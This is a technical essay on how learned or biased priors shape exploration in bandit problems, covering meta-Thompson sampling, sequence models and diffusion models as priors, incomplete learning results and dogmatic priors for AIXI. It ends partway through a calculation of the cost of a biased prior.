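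The same limit applies to Gaussian rewards. If an arm's mean reward varies across tasks around the prior mean with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and rewards have noise variance $\sigma^2$, then $n$ pulls of the arm in one task add $n/(n\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2)$ to the agent's precision about that prior mean. With the experiment's values, $\sigma_0=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, one pull adds about 1, 200 pulls add about 67, and unlimited pulls would add 100. A prior learned from three long tasks is therefore based on roughly three observations of how tasks differ, even if the logs contain millions of clicks.

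Kveton and colleagues ran 20 tasks of 200 rounds each and averaged over 100 runs. After a few tasks, their agent's regret grew at close to the rate of an agent that knew the true prior. Thompson sampling that ignored the link between tasks had to explore from scratch in each one. The advantage shrank as the variation between tasks approached the initial uncertainty about the prior, since past tasks then give little information about the next one. To prove their regret bound, they had to make the agent pull every arm once at the end of each task. They knew of no lower bound on how often Thompson sampling with a wrong prior pulls each arm, and without these forced pulls the distribution over priors might never improve.

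Later variants change how the agent uses its distribution over priors. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) averages over the possible priors instead of drawing one. For Gaussian priors, this gives a wider starting belief, which narrows as the agent completes more tasks. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) uses the mean of the distribution, so the starting belief doesn't include the agent's remaining uncertainty about the prior mean.

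### From text to a Beta prior

These methods give the same prior to every new arm that they can't tell apart, but a headline already carries some information about its own click rate. Cai and colleagues, in the July 2026 version of their paper, describe a network that reads the text $Z$ and outputs two positive numbers, $\alpha(Z)$ and $\beta(Z)$. These are the parameters of a Beta prior for that particular headline. After $t$ showings, the predicted probability of a click is

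$$\hat p(Y_{t+1}=1\mid Z,Y_{1:t})=\frac{\alpha(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{t}Y_j}{\alpha(Z)+\beta(Z)+t}$$

The network does its work once, before the first reader arrives, and counting does the rest.

The network is trained on records of past articles. It predicts each response in a record from the headline and the earlier responses, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual response. By minimising this log loss, the network learns the prior's strength, $\alpha+\beta$, as well as its mean. If headlines of some type have had very different click rates, a strong prior predicts badly after the first hundred responses, so training lowers $\alpha+\beta$ for that type. If their click rates have been similar, training raises it. Without the headline text, minimising this loss is the same as empirical Bayes.

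### Predicting the next outcome

The formula above builds in a Beta prior and Bayes' rule. A more general sequence model takes the text and the responses so far and outputs a probability for the next response, without an explicit prior or update rule. If it predicts well enough, it must behave as though it had a prior and updated it on the responses.

For example, suppose that half of all past arms had a mean reward of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, and that their descriptions were identical. Among 1,000 records, about 400 start with a success, and about 200 of those have a success next. About 600 start with a failure, and about 200 of those have a success next. A model that matches these frequencies predicts 0.4 at the start, 0.5 after a success and 0.33 after a failure. Bayes' rule, with a prior of one half on each mean, gives the same predictions.

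The general argument has two steps. Log loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probability equals the true frequency of the next outcome given everything seen so far. That frequency is the posterior mean of the unknown rate $\eta$:

$$p(Y_{t+1}=1\mid Z,Y_{1:t})=\int \eta\; p(\eta\mid Z,Y_{1:t})\,d\eta$$

A model with the lowest possible loss reproduces Bayesian updating for the population its training data came from. The prior is that population, as far as the network has learned it. At decision time the weights stay fixed, and the model's beliefs change only because its input includes a longer history. A real network only approximates Bayesian updating because its size and training data are finite. Its total excess loss over a record equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of records to the network's distribution.

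Feeding a network made-up histories reveals its prior. Its prediction with no history is the prior mean $m$. Under a Beta prior of strength $s$, one success raises the prediction by $(1-m)/(s+1)$, so the size of the increase gives $s$. For arm B, the prediction would rise from 0.20 to 0.238, which corresponds to a strength of 20.

### Why one predicted outcome is not enough

An agent can predict the next outcome accurately without knowing how much it could learn from observing it. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. The first is fair, and its tosses are independent. The second always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Before the first toss, the correct probability of heads is one half for both coins. After one toss, every later toss of the second coin is certain, while the probability for the fair coin is still one half.

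Suppose that heads pays 1 and that another arm pays 0.6 for certain. The sure arm is always a better choice than the fair coin, but in any long game the fixed coin is worth tossing once to see how it lands. A model's prediction for the next toss is the same for both coins, but its predictions for a whole sequence differ. If a good model generates 500 tosses one at a time, each conditional on those before, the fraction of heads for the fair coin is between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of attempts. For the fixed coin it is always 0 or 1. The spread of this fraction across attempts measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. The noise in single tosses, called aleatoric uncertainty, mostly averages out.

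Several published methods generate one outcome for each arm and pull the arm with the best outcome. If two arms give rewards of 0 or 1 and the agent knows their means are 0.6 and 0.5, this rule, with ties broken at random, pulls the worse arm 45% of the time, however long it runs. Cai and colleagues note that the papers that proposed the rule tested it on problems with almost no reward noise, where the flaw hardly shows. In their own comparison, its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

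Generating many outcomes for each arm independently also fails, because their average converges to the predicted mean. The agent then greedily picks the arm with the highest predicted mean and doesn't explore on purpose.

### Thompson sampling by filling in missing outcomes

Cai and colleagues treat an agent's uncertainty as missing data. They picture a table with one row for each arm and one column for each round. Each entry is the reward the arm would pay in that round, and the agent has seen only the entries for its own pulls. An agent that could see the whole table would have no uncertainty left about which arm is best. Their algorithm works as follows:

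1. Take an arm's description and the real outcomes observed for it so far.
2. Draw the next outcome from the sequence model, add it to the row as if it were real, and draw the following one from the model given everything now in the row. Continue until the row is full.
3. Do the same for every other arm, and average each row over its real and generated entries.
4. Pull the arm with the highest average.
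5. Discard all the generated outcomes, record the real one, and begin again.

This is Thompson sampling without an explicit posterior. If the model is accurate, the completed table has the same distribution as the true table given the data so far, so the agent still chooses each action with the probability that it is optimal given that data.

Arm B shows how the generated outcomes reflect the prior. Under Beta(4,16), the first generated outcome is a success with probability 0.2. A success raises the probability of success for the next one to 5/21, and a failure lowers it to 4/21. Because each outcome makes the same outcome more likely next time, different attempts settle at different averages. Over long rows, those averages follow the Beta(4,16) distribution. The average for B exceeds A's 0.5 in about 0.2% of attempts, the same rate at which ordinary Thompson sampling would try B, so storing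 the prior in a network doesn't reduce its bias.

An imperfect sequence model adds a regret penalty that depends on its excess offline prediction loss. Each decision also takes a lot of computation. Cai and colleagues saw similar regret when they generated 500 outcomes per arm instead of filling in every row, but with ten arms that is still 5,000 outcomes per decision.

### How well the method works

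The first test used synthetic arms, each described by two numbers. An arm was equally likely to be poor, with an expected success rate below 10%, or very good, with an expected rate above 90%. A single Beta distribution can't reproduce this mixture. Cai and colleagues trained a small general-purpose network on 2,500 past arms and then ran 500 trials with ten arms each. This network's regret was close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. The network that outputs Beta parameters did worse, but it still beat both an upper-confidence rule and Thompson sampling from a uniform prior.

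They also compared rules for choosing arms, using the same trained model for each. Generating whole sequences did better than both shortcuts described above, the greedy policy, and a policy that chose at random 10% of the time.

The news test used about 11,400 articles from a public Microsoft dataset, with 9,122 for training and 2,280 held out. The sequence model included DistilBERT, a small language model that processed the headlines, and training adjusted its weights too. To check the model's uncertainty estimates, the researchers generated sequences for each held-out article before any reader had responded, and used them to build intervals for its click rate. The intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. They were slightly narrower than the intervals from a version of the model that used only the article's category instead of its headline.

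An ensemble of 50 networks, a common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty, did very badly on this check. Cai and colleagues suggest that an ensemble measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. With enough past data, the 50 networks can agree precisely on the average click rate of articles with a certain kind of headline. But the click rates of individual articles can still vary widely, and the agent needs to know how far the current article's rate may be from the average.

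The models that read headlines had the lowest regret on the news task, but only modestly lower than Thompson sampling from a uniform prior. One reason may be that the researchers shifted all the click rates, keeping their order, so that they centred on 50%. This sped up learning, but it also gave the uniform prior roughly the right mean. The gain might therefore be larger on raw click rates, for which the uniform prior's mean is far too high. Other aspects of the test favoured the learned prior, because the held-out articles came from the same collection as the training articles and were also used to choose the training settings.

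### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, store the prior in a different form. Their decision-pretrained transformer, a network of the type behind most language models, predicts the best action without predicting rewards. In training, a simulator draws a task and generates a log of actions and rewards from it, and the network learns to predict the best action for that task from the log alone. The best action is known during training because the simulator created the task.

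On a new task, the log starts empty. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from these probabilities and adds the result to the log. The lowest-loss prediction is the posterior probability that each action is best, so sampling from it is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence assuming that the network fits its training distribution exactly.

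The network was trained on tasks with five arms, whose mean rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 500 rounds on 200 new tasks, it matched the upper-confidence rule and Thompson sampling, although no part of the training rewarded exploration. In another test, the rewards depended on a few hidden features that the arms shared, and the training logs came from a Thompson sampler that ignored those features. The network did far better than that sampler and came close to an algorithm that was given the features. It could outperform the sampler because it was trained to predict the labeled correct choice from the logged evidence, rather than to imitate the logged choices.

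*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats this training scheme as a special case of a general framework, finds that the algorithm the network learns does not depend on which algorithm produced the logs. Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for logs whose choices used only past results. The choice of logs matters only when experts who already knew the best action chose some of the entries, because an action's frequency is then evidence that it is good. A network trained on such logs became more cautious on offline data and favoured actions with a high guaranteed value over uncertain ones.

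Cai and colleagues compared predicting the best action with predicting rewards, using nearly identical networks. With 2,500 past arms to learn from, the two approaches had about the same regret. With only 25, predicting rewards was much better. They suspect this is because a best-action label only ranks the arms, while rewards also reflect how much better one arm is than another. Predicting the best action takes much less compute, since each decision needs one pass through the network and no generated outcomes. It also requires knowing the best action in each training task, although in navigation tasks Lee and colleagues lost little when they used another trained agent's actions as labels.

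### Different choices for different readers

A news site usually wants to show different articles to different people. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case, called a contextual bandit because the agent sees some information, the context, before each choice. The sequence model also takes the reader's features as input. At each decision, the agent generates the features of future readers and fills in every missing outcome, including how past readers would have responded to articles they never saw. It then fits a policy to the completed table, for example a set of decision trees that assign an article to each reader. It uses that policy only for the current reader, then discards it along with the generated data.

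Because fitting the policy is a separate step, a designer can build in resource limits or fairness rules without changing the sequence model. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 500 synthetic tasks and 500 news tasks, each with ten arms and 500 rounds. It had clearly lower regret than greedy, partly random and softmax choices from the same sequence model, and lower regret than two standard contextual algorithms with no learned prior. Regret is measured against the best policy in the class the designer chose, so it can be low even when the class contains no good policy. The method also assumes that the agent knows the distribution of readers, which a site could estimate from visits without click data.

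### Diffusion models as priors

The sequence models in these experiments treat arms separately, so clicks on one headline don't affect predictions for the others. Diffusion models can represent a joint prior over all the arms. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples through many small steps. If it is trained on the mean rewards of all arms in past tasks, it generates plausible sets of mean rewards that reflect which arms tend to be good or bad together.

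The hard part is conditioning such a model on new evidence. *Thompson Sampling with Diffusion Generative Prior* (2023) corrects the sample after each generation step to keep it consistent with the observed rewards. *Diffusion Models Meet Contextual Bandits* (2024) extends this approach to choices that depend on context, and analyses the Bayesian regret for linear rewards. Many methods of this kind steer the samples with the gradient of the log likelihood. *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) points out that they become unstable when this gradient is large. The gradient is a sum over observations, so it can grow as evidence accumulates, which is when the evidence should override the prior. The paper instead uses an approximation modelled on the exact update for Gaussian priors.

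*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) uses a diffusion-style prior to make Thompson sampling practical with thousands of arms. The arms' parameters depend on a shared chain of hidden variables, so a result on one arm also updates the agent's estimates for similar arms. With 10,000 arms and ten parameters each, a full table of covariances between parameters has ten billion entries, while the chain lets Aouali's method store only on the order of a million numbers. Sharing evidence speeds up learning if the learned structure is right, but if it is wrong, a misleading result on one arm can lower the estimates for arms the agent has never pulled.

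## Why can a biased prior persist when the agent chooses what it observes?

The agent's beliefs determine which arm it pulls, and it sees a reward only from that arm. An arm that looks bad therefore yields no data and goes on looking bad. In the two-arm example, the agent's belief about arm B is Beta(4,16), and pulling arm A leaves it unchanged. As long as the agent keeps pulling A, its estimate for B comes entirely from the prior. The theorems on when beliefs wash out do not apply, because they assume that informative observations keep coming whatever the agent believes.

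Even a planning agent, which counts the value of information, won't pull B unless its horizon is very long. If a reward one round later counts $\delta$ times as much as a reward now, with discount factor $\delta < 1$, the agent's effective horizon is about $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds, or 100 rounds for $\delta=0.99$. Under the agent's own prior, one pull of B lowers expected reward by 0.3, and even perfect knowledge of B would add only about 0.076 per 1,000 rounds. The pull can't be worthwhile unless the horizon is longer than about 4,000 rounds, and it has to be much longer than that because one pull reveals very little.

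### Wrong beliefs and lost rewards

In the two-arm example, the agent's wrong estimate of B makes it lose 0.1 in every round, but a wrong estimate doesn't always cause regret. If B's true mean were 0.4, the agent would still estimate it as 0.2 forever, and its regret would be zero because A would be the better arm.

A biased prior can permanently distort an agent's beliefs without reducing its long-run average payoff. The prior's effect on payoffs washes out when the agent's average loss per round goes to zero, which only requires the agent to learn enough to choose well. In the bandit literature, incomplete learning usually means that the agent may never identify the best arm, however long it plays. That failure reduces its reward, whereas a wrong estimate for an arm it is right to avoid does not.

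### Settling on the worse arm

An agent can fail to learn which arm is best even without a biased prior. In a 1974 paper that treated a seller's choice of price as a two-armed bandit, Michael Rothschild showed that an agent with a discount factor below 1 can follow the Bayes-optimal policy and still settle on the worse arm for good. Jacko quotes a 2000 paper by Brezzi and Lai that gives a simple proof of this incomplete learning for discounted bandits with many arms. The proof generalises Rothschild's result and a 1992 result by Banks and Sundaram for priors with finitely many hypotheses.

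A small calculation shows how it happens. Give arm B a uniform prior in place of Beta(4,16), keep its true mean at 0.6, and set $\delta=0.8$. The first pull of B costs nothing in expectation, since the agent expects 0.5 from either arm, and it may reveal something useful. The agent therefore pulls B. With probability 0.4 the pull fails, and the belief becomes Beta(1,2), with mean 1/3. A second pull would now cost

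$$\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16$$

in expected reward. Perfect knowledge of B would be worth 1/24 per round under Beta(1,2), and all later rounds together have weight $\delta/(1-\delta)=4$, so perfect knowledge would be worth exactly 1/6. One more pull can't provide perfect knowledge, so the agent goes back to A. It learns nothing more about B after that, so it never has a reason to return. This agent ends up on the worse arm in at least 40% of runs.

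A more patient agent is less likely to give up on B, but it still can. At $\delta=0.99$, by the same argument, four failures in a row are enough to make it give up, which happens in 2.6% of runs. Giving up is correct by the agent's own standards, because given what it has seen, another pull of B has a lower expected value than a pull of A.

The result depends on discounting. Jacko lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins index rule, which computes a number for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest, leads to incomplete learning. Frank Kelly proved in 1981 that the rule learns completely when there is no discounting. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the rule's choices over any fixed number of early rounds become those of always pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far. Under this limiting rule, every arm that sometimes fails keeps getting pulled. If an agent followed it forever, the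 prior's influence on its beliefs would fade, but its payoffs would be poor. With two unknown arms whose means are 0.5 and 0.6, it would pull the worse arm four times for every five pulls of the better one.

A greedy agent puts no value on information and does worse than a planner. With the uniform prior, it stays with B as long as B has at least as many successes as failures. The difference between the two counts is a random walk that goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, so the agent eventually abandons B with probability $0.4/0.6$, or two thirds. With a Beta(6,4) prior, whose mean is correct, it still abandons B in 30% of runs, compared with about 0.02% for Beta(60,40). A correct mean therefore gives little protection against abandoning B unless the prior is also strong enough to withstand a run of failures.

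*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that greedy choice fails this way quite generally. In its model, based on online reviews, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier ratings, choose one of two products and leave a rating. Each product starts with $N_0$ ratings. If every customer picks the product with the higher average, and the products are close in quality, then the probability that nobody ever picks the better one is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. With 100 initial ratings, $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ is one in ten, but the bound also includes a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

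Two independent events together produce the failure. First, the better product's initial ratings average somewhat below its true mean, which is common. Second, the worse product's average never falls below a level slightly higher than that, however many customers rate it. As the gap between that level and the worse product's true mean narrows, the chance of the second event shrinks only in proportion. When both events happen, every customer sees the worse product ahead, so the better one gets no new ratings.

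The result also covers customers who start with independent Beta priors and choose by posterior mean. Pessimism about uncertain products doesn't help. A fixed amount of optimism makes the failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. However, a small share of consistently optimistic customers can greatly reduce the whole population's losses, because their purchases produce ratings that the others wouldn't.

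### When patience is enough

If impatience is what stops an agent from learning, a very patient agent should lose little. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove this for a wide class of priors. Suppose that each arm has a finite set of possible rewards, and write $\theta$ for the unknown probabilities of all the rewards on all the arms. The prior $q_0$ must have the form

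$$q_0(d\theta)=f(\theta)\,D(d\theta),\qquad 0<c_-\le f(\theta)\le c_+<\infty$$

where $D$ is a product of independent Dirichlet distributions, one for each arm. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to arms with more than two possible rewards. The function $f$ can make beliefs about different arms depend on each other, but it has to stay between two positive constants.

A severely biased prior can meet the condition. Beta(4,16) meets it with $f=1$, but a uniform prior between 0 and 0.4 does not, because its density is zero above 0.4.

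Fudenberg and He measure the loss by discounted regret, scaled so that it is an average per round:

$$R_\delta(\theta,\sigma)=(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\delta^t\,(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the agent's policy and $a_t$ is the arm it pulls in round $t$. Their theorem implies that

$$\lim_{\delta\to 1}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \sup_{\sigma}\ R_\delta(\theta,\sigma)=0$$

where the suprema cover every possible truth and every Bayes-optimal policy. Economists already knew that regret averaged over the prior goes to zero as agents become patient. That is a weak guarantee when the prior is biased, as the two-arm example showed. The new theorem bounds the regret at the worst possible truth.

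The worst case matters because the truth can change with the agents' patience. In an example from Fudenberg and He, commuters choose between two roads. Road B has a known average delay of 0.5. Road A has a delay of 1 with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and 0 otherwise. Each commuter has a Beta(3,1) prior, with a mean of 0.75, for the probability of delay on A. If the discount factor is below 1/3, all commuters always take B, and A stays empty even though it would have no delay. The perfect-knowledge argument for arm B shows that the same holds for any discount factor below 16/17 (about 0.94). As commuters become more patient, some try A and it fills up, until about half of them use it and the two roads are equally good.

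The proof starts with the loss that the agent itself expects. One simple plan for a horizon of $H$ rounds is to try every arm $m$ times and then stay with the arm that has the best average. This plan loses at most about $m$ in total during the trials, and about $1/\sqrt m$ in each later round because it chose the arm from only $m$ samples. Setting $m=H^{2/3}$ balances the two losses and gives a loss per round of order $H^{-1/3}$. The agent expects an optimal policy to do at least as well as this plan.

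This bounds the loss that the agent expects, which could be much lower than its actual loss. The condition on the prior connects the two by ensuring that, with high probability, the posterior always keeps at least a fixed amount of probability near the truth. If the agent expects a small loss, the loss at values near the truth therefore can't be large. Most of the technical work in the proof is showing that this step holds for every possible truth at once.

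The theorem doesn't give a sharp rate, so we can't use it to work out how patient an agent with a particular prior has to be. For Beta(4,16), a horizon of 4,000 rounds is too short. The agent's loss per round goes to zero in the limit, but at any ordinary horizon it loses 0.1 every round.

### A prior that discourages the decisive test

With passive data, a prior over a few simple hypotheses only has to put some probability near the truth, but that is not enough when the agent chooses its own data. Fudenberg and He show this with two arms, A and B, that can each pay 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent's prior puts 90% probability on A always paying 0.5 and B always paying 0. It spreads the other 10% evenly over all possible pairs of reward distributions, so it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth. In fact, A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1.

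One pull of B would show whether the favoured hypothesis is true, because a reward of 1 is impossible under it. But for every $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, every Bayes-optimal policy pulls A forever. The agent believes it can test the hypothesis by pulling A, since A will probably soon give a reward other than 0.5 if the hypothesis is wrong. It can try B then, so it sees no reason to risk a reward of 0 now.

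A never does pay anything else, and each reward of 0.5 makes the agent more confident. After $n$ rewards of 0.5, the odds in favour of the hypothesis are

$$\frac{9\,(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

to one. They start at 9, reach 594 after ten rounds, and exceed 46,000 after a hundred. The agent loses 0.5 per round, and greater patience makes no difference. Nor does the problem occur only at this one truth. If A very occasionally pays something else, the agent will eventually try B, but it may wait longer than its whole effective horizon to do so.

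The example works only if the arms are dependent under the prior. If the agent treated them as independent, rewards from A would be no evidence about B, so the agent would have no reason to wait for them before trying B. A prior that shares information across arms can therefore stop the agent from ever testing one arm because of its results on another.

Fudenberg and He also construct a three-player game in which no single hypothesis has positive probability. Two players could each learn something important by taking a risk, but each believes that the other will probably take it soon. Both wait, so neither learns, and what they observe while waiting makes them more pessimistic. It is an open question whether a smooth but correlated prior can cause the same failure in an ordinary bandit.

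### A seller who never learns the demand curve

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study an agent that chooses from a continuous range of actions. In their pricing example, a seller sets a price $x$ and observes demand

$$y=a+bx+\text{noise}$$

The noise is normal with variance 1. The seller knows that demand has this form but doesn't know the intercept $a$ or the slope $b$, and starts with a normal prior over both. Its profit is $(x-k)y$, where $k$ is the cost per unit. The seller follows a Bayes-optimal policy, so it takes into account what it will learn from each price.

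For every discount factor below 1 and every optimal policy, the seller's estimate of the slope converges to a wrong value with probability 1. This holds for almost every true demand curve that meets certain regularity conditions. In the pricing example, the curves that fail these conditions lie on five lines in the plane of intercepts and slopes, and a normal prior gives those lines zero probability. So before the seller sets its first price, it is certain that it will end up with the wrong slope, and it still considers the policy the best one available.

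The reason lies in how the seller learns a slope. Let $V_t$ be the precision of its slope estimate after $t$ rounds, $\bar x_t$ its average price so far, and $A_t$ the number of observations so far, including those the prior is worth. Then

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\frac{A_t}{A_t+1}\,(x_{t+1}-\bar x_t)^2$$

A price equal to the past average adds no precision to the seller's estimate of the slope. To learn the slope completely, the seller has to keep varying its prices enough that the squared differences from the average add up to infinity. But as its beliefs become more precise, each new observation changes them less, so the best price moves less. Deliberate experiments don't make up for this. A small deviation from the best price has a cost proportional to its square, and the value of the information it yields is also proportional to its square. For a seller with a fixed discount factor, this value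 eventually becomes too small to justify the variation that learning requires.

Kaji and colleagues simulated sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 over 1,000 periods, with 256 runs for each prior. The true demand curve was $1-x$ and the cost was zero, so the best price was 0.5, with an expected profit of 0.25. Sellers who started with an estimated slope of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 ended with a median slope of −1.57. Sellers who started at −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, ended with a median of −0.66. The true slope, −1, was within one and a half standard deviations of both starting estimates, so neither prior was extreme.

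These sellers see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. A seller can settle at a price where its estimated demand curve crosses the true one, so it predicts demand correctly at the only price it charges. With zero cost, a seller who believes the slope is $b$ settles at a price of $1/(1-b)$. An estimated slope of −1.57 is wrong by 57%, but it leads to a price of 0.39 and an expected profit only about 5% below the best possible. An estimated slope of −0.66 is wrong by 34%, and it leads to a price of 0.60 and a loss of about 4%.

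Kaji and colleagues also show that if the prior is concentrated enough near one of these self-confirming wrong beliefs, the agent's beliefs stay near it with probability as close to 1 as desired. In another of their examples, a firm learns how its sales respond to advertising. Simulated firms all started from the same prior, but some settled near a wrong estimate of this response while others kept learning.

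### Why patience and incomplete learning are compatible

Fudenberg and He prove that patient Bayes-optimal agents do almost as well as agents who know the truth, while Kaji and colleagues prove that Bayes-optimal agents almost never learn the truth. These results are compatible because the first concerns rewards as the discount factor approaches 1, and the second concerns beliefs at a fixed discount factor. A seller can be wrong about the slope of demand forever and still set a price close to the best one.

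Rothschild's result is compatible with the first theorem for a similar reason. At a fixed discount factor, an agent can settle on the worse arm with positive probability, and the theorem requires only that the expected loss from this shrink as the agent becomes more patient. In the example with the uniform prior, the lower bound on the probability of giving up on B after early failures falls from 40% at $\delta=0.8$ to 2.6% at $\delta=0.99$.

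Fudenberg and He also assume finitely many actions and outcomes, while the seller chooses from a continuous range of prices and sees normally distributed demand, so their theorem doesn't directly bound the seller's loss. Kaji and colleagues treat infinite patience separately, using long-run average reward to judge policies. Under that standard, a policy that learns the slope completely and converges to the best price is optimal, because its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which is the usual standard in bandit theory. But for every discount factor below 1, any policy with a positive probability of learning the slope at regular parameters is suboptimal.

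### Dogmatic priors

In a bandit, a pull can at worst waste a round. In a more general environment, an action can have lasting consequences, and a prior can then keep the agent from trying anything new. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy under a prior that gives positive probability to every computable environment. AIXI therefore obeys Cromwell's rule about as fully as an agent can.

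Leike and Hutter show that this doesn't protect it. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary prior mixture of all the environments. Now add an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

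where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift the balance between them. The posterior probability of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating from $\pi$ is then worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

The agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects doing so to give more than $\varepsilon$ reward per round. In a bandit, such a prior can keep it on any arm with a positive average reward. Suppose that arm A gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent assigns more than 50% probability to a single pull of any other arm ending all future reward. The agent will then never try another arm, even if one gives a reward of 1.

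Leike and Hutter also give a prediction example, where the agent earns 1 for every bit it guesses correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get half. The agent learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it doesn't learn what other policies would have earned.

The construction works for any Bayesian agent whose class of environments can include such threats, if someone is free to choose the weights. An agent that cares only about the next reward is an exception, because a threat about the future can't deter it, so it succeeds at predicting bits. A Bayes-optimal agent also ends up acting optimally if it can always get back to any state, so that no mistake is permanent, and its effective horizon grows without limit.

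### Thompson sampling in general environments

The Bayes-optimal agent in these examples avoids a test because it expects the test to lose too much reward. Thompson sampling doesn't make that calculation. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version for environments in which the best action may depend on the entire history. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The class of environments must be countable and contain the true one, with positive prior probability on it.

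Let $V^*$ be the value, in expected discounted reward, of acting optimally from the current moment, and $V^{TS}$ the value of continuing with Thompson sampling. Both refer to the true environment. Leike and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*-V^{TS}\right]\to 0$$

as time goes on. This is called asymptotic optimality in mean, and it holds for every environment in the class and for every prior of this kind, including dogmatic ones. Payoffs wash out, in the sense that the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best attainable one from that point disappears.

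The proof depends on the posterior probability of the true environment never going to zero, and on the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour becoming accurate. Any environment that keeps a substantial posterior probability also keeps a substantial chance of being drawn, so the agent regularly follows the best policy for it. If the true environment responded to that policy differently, the agent would see the difference and the posterior would change. Eventually, the environments that still have much probability match the true one in the results of each other's best policies, so the best policy for any of them is nearly the best for the true one. The agent may still be unable to tell the true environment from others that behave the same way along the paths it takes.

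The requirement that the truth have positive prior probability is restrictive. In the example with 90% on one hypothesis, every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability, but the exact truth has none. Thompson sampling tries B with probability 5% in the first round, and each reward of 0.5 from A lowers that probability, to below 0.1% after ten such rewards. These probabilities add up to only about 10% over all rounds, so Thompson sampling pulls A forever in roughly 90% of runs.

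The theorem also allows mistakes to continue. Leike and colleagues describe a set of environments in which a better path may open at some unknown later date. If it never opens, Thompson sampling still checks infinitely often and incurs a fixed loss each time. The checks become rarer, so the expected loss goes to zero, but the loss in any single run doesn't converge to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence either.

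In some problems, the extra exploration loses more reward than it gains. Suppose that arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm out of $n$ others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that always pulls arm 1 has a regret of 10 over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling keeps searching for the arm that gives 1, which takes about 500 pulls on average, nearly all with no reward.

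The most serious limitation concerns traps, situations with low reward that the agent can't leave. Once the agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad, so every action is optimal, and the agent meets the definition of asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain something valuable. To prove that total regret grows more slowly than time, they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the discounting meets some mild conditions.

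With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic prior gives a probability of 91% to the environment that punishes any deviation from the policy $\pi$. A Bayes-optimal agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 per round. A Thompson sampling agent draws a different environment about one time in eleven, and may then deviate. A single deviation is enough to reveal whether the punishment is real, but if it is, the agent loses all its future reward.

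## How much does a biased prior cost Thompson sampling?

In the two-arm example, the Bayes-optimal policy never pulls arm B. Thompson sampling does pull it eventually, but the wait is long. The agent pulls B only when its draw from Beta(4,16) exceeds 0.5, A's known mean. The probability of such a draw equals the probability of getting at most 3 heads in 19 tosses of a fair coin:

$$P(\theta_B>0.5)=\frac{1+19+171+969}{2^{19}}=\frac{1160}{524288}\approx 0.0022$$

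Pulling A doesn't change this number, so the agent waits 452 rounds on average before it first tries B. In about one in nine runs, it still hasn't tried B after 1,000 rounds. An agent that saw one result from B every round would need 60 rounds for its estimate to reach 0.5.

The first observation of B doesn't settle much. A success cuts the average wait for the next observation to 169 rounds, and a failure lengthens it to 776. The first three observations of B take about 1,240 rounds on average.

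The wait grows much faster with the prior's strength than the required evidence does:

| Prior for B (mean 0.2) | Strength | Observations needed to reach 0.5 | Average wait for the first pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 10 | 30 | 51 rounds |
| Beta(4,16) | 20 | 60 | 452 rounds |
| Beta(8,32) | 40 | 120 | about 28,500 rounds |

If a prior gives the truth probability p, the amount of passive data needed to override it grows only as log(1/p). But Thompson sampling must first sample the truth, which takes 1/p draws on average.

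We can also add up the whole loss. Let $p_n$ be the probability of a draw above 0.5 once the agent has pulled B $n$ times. The agent pulls A on average $1/p_n-1$ times before its next pull of B, so over an unlimited horizon the expected number of pulls of A is

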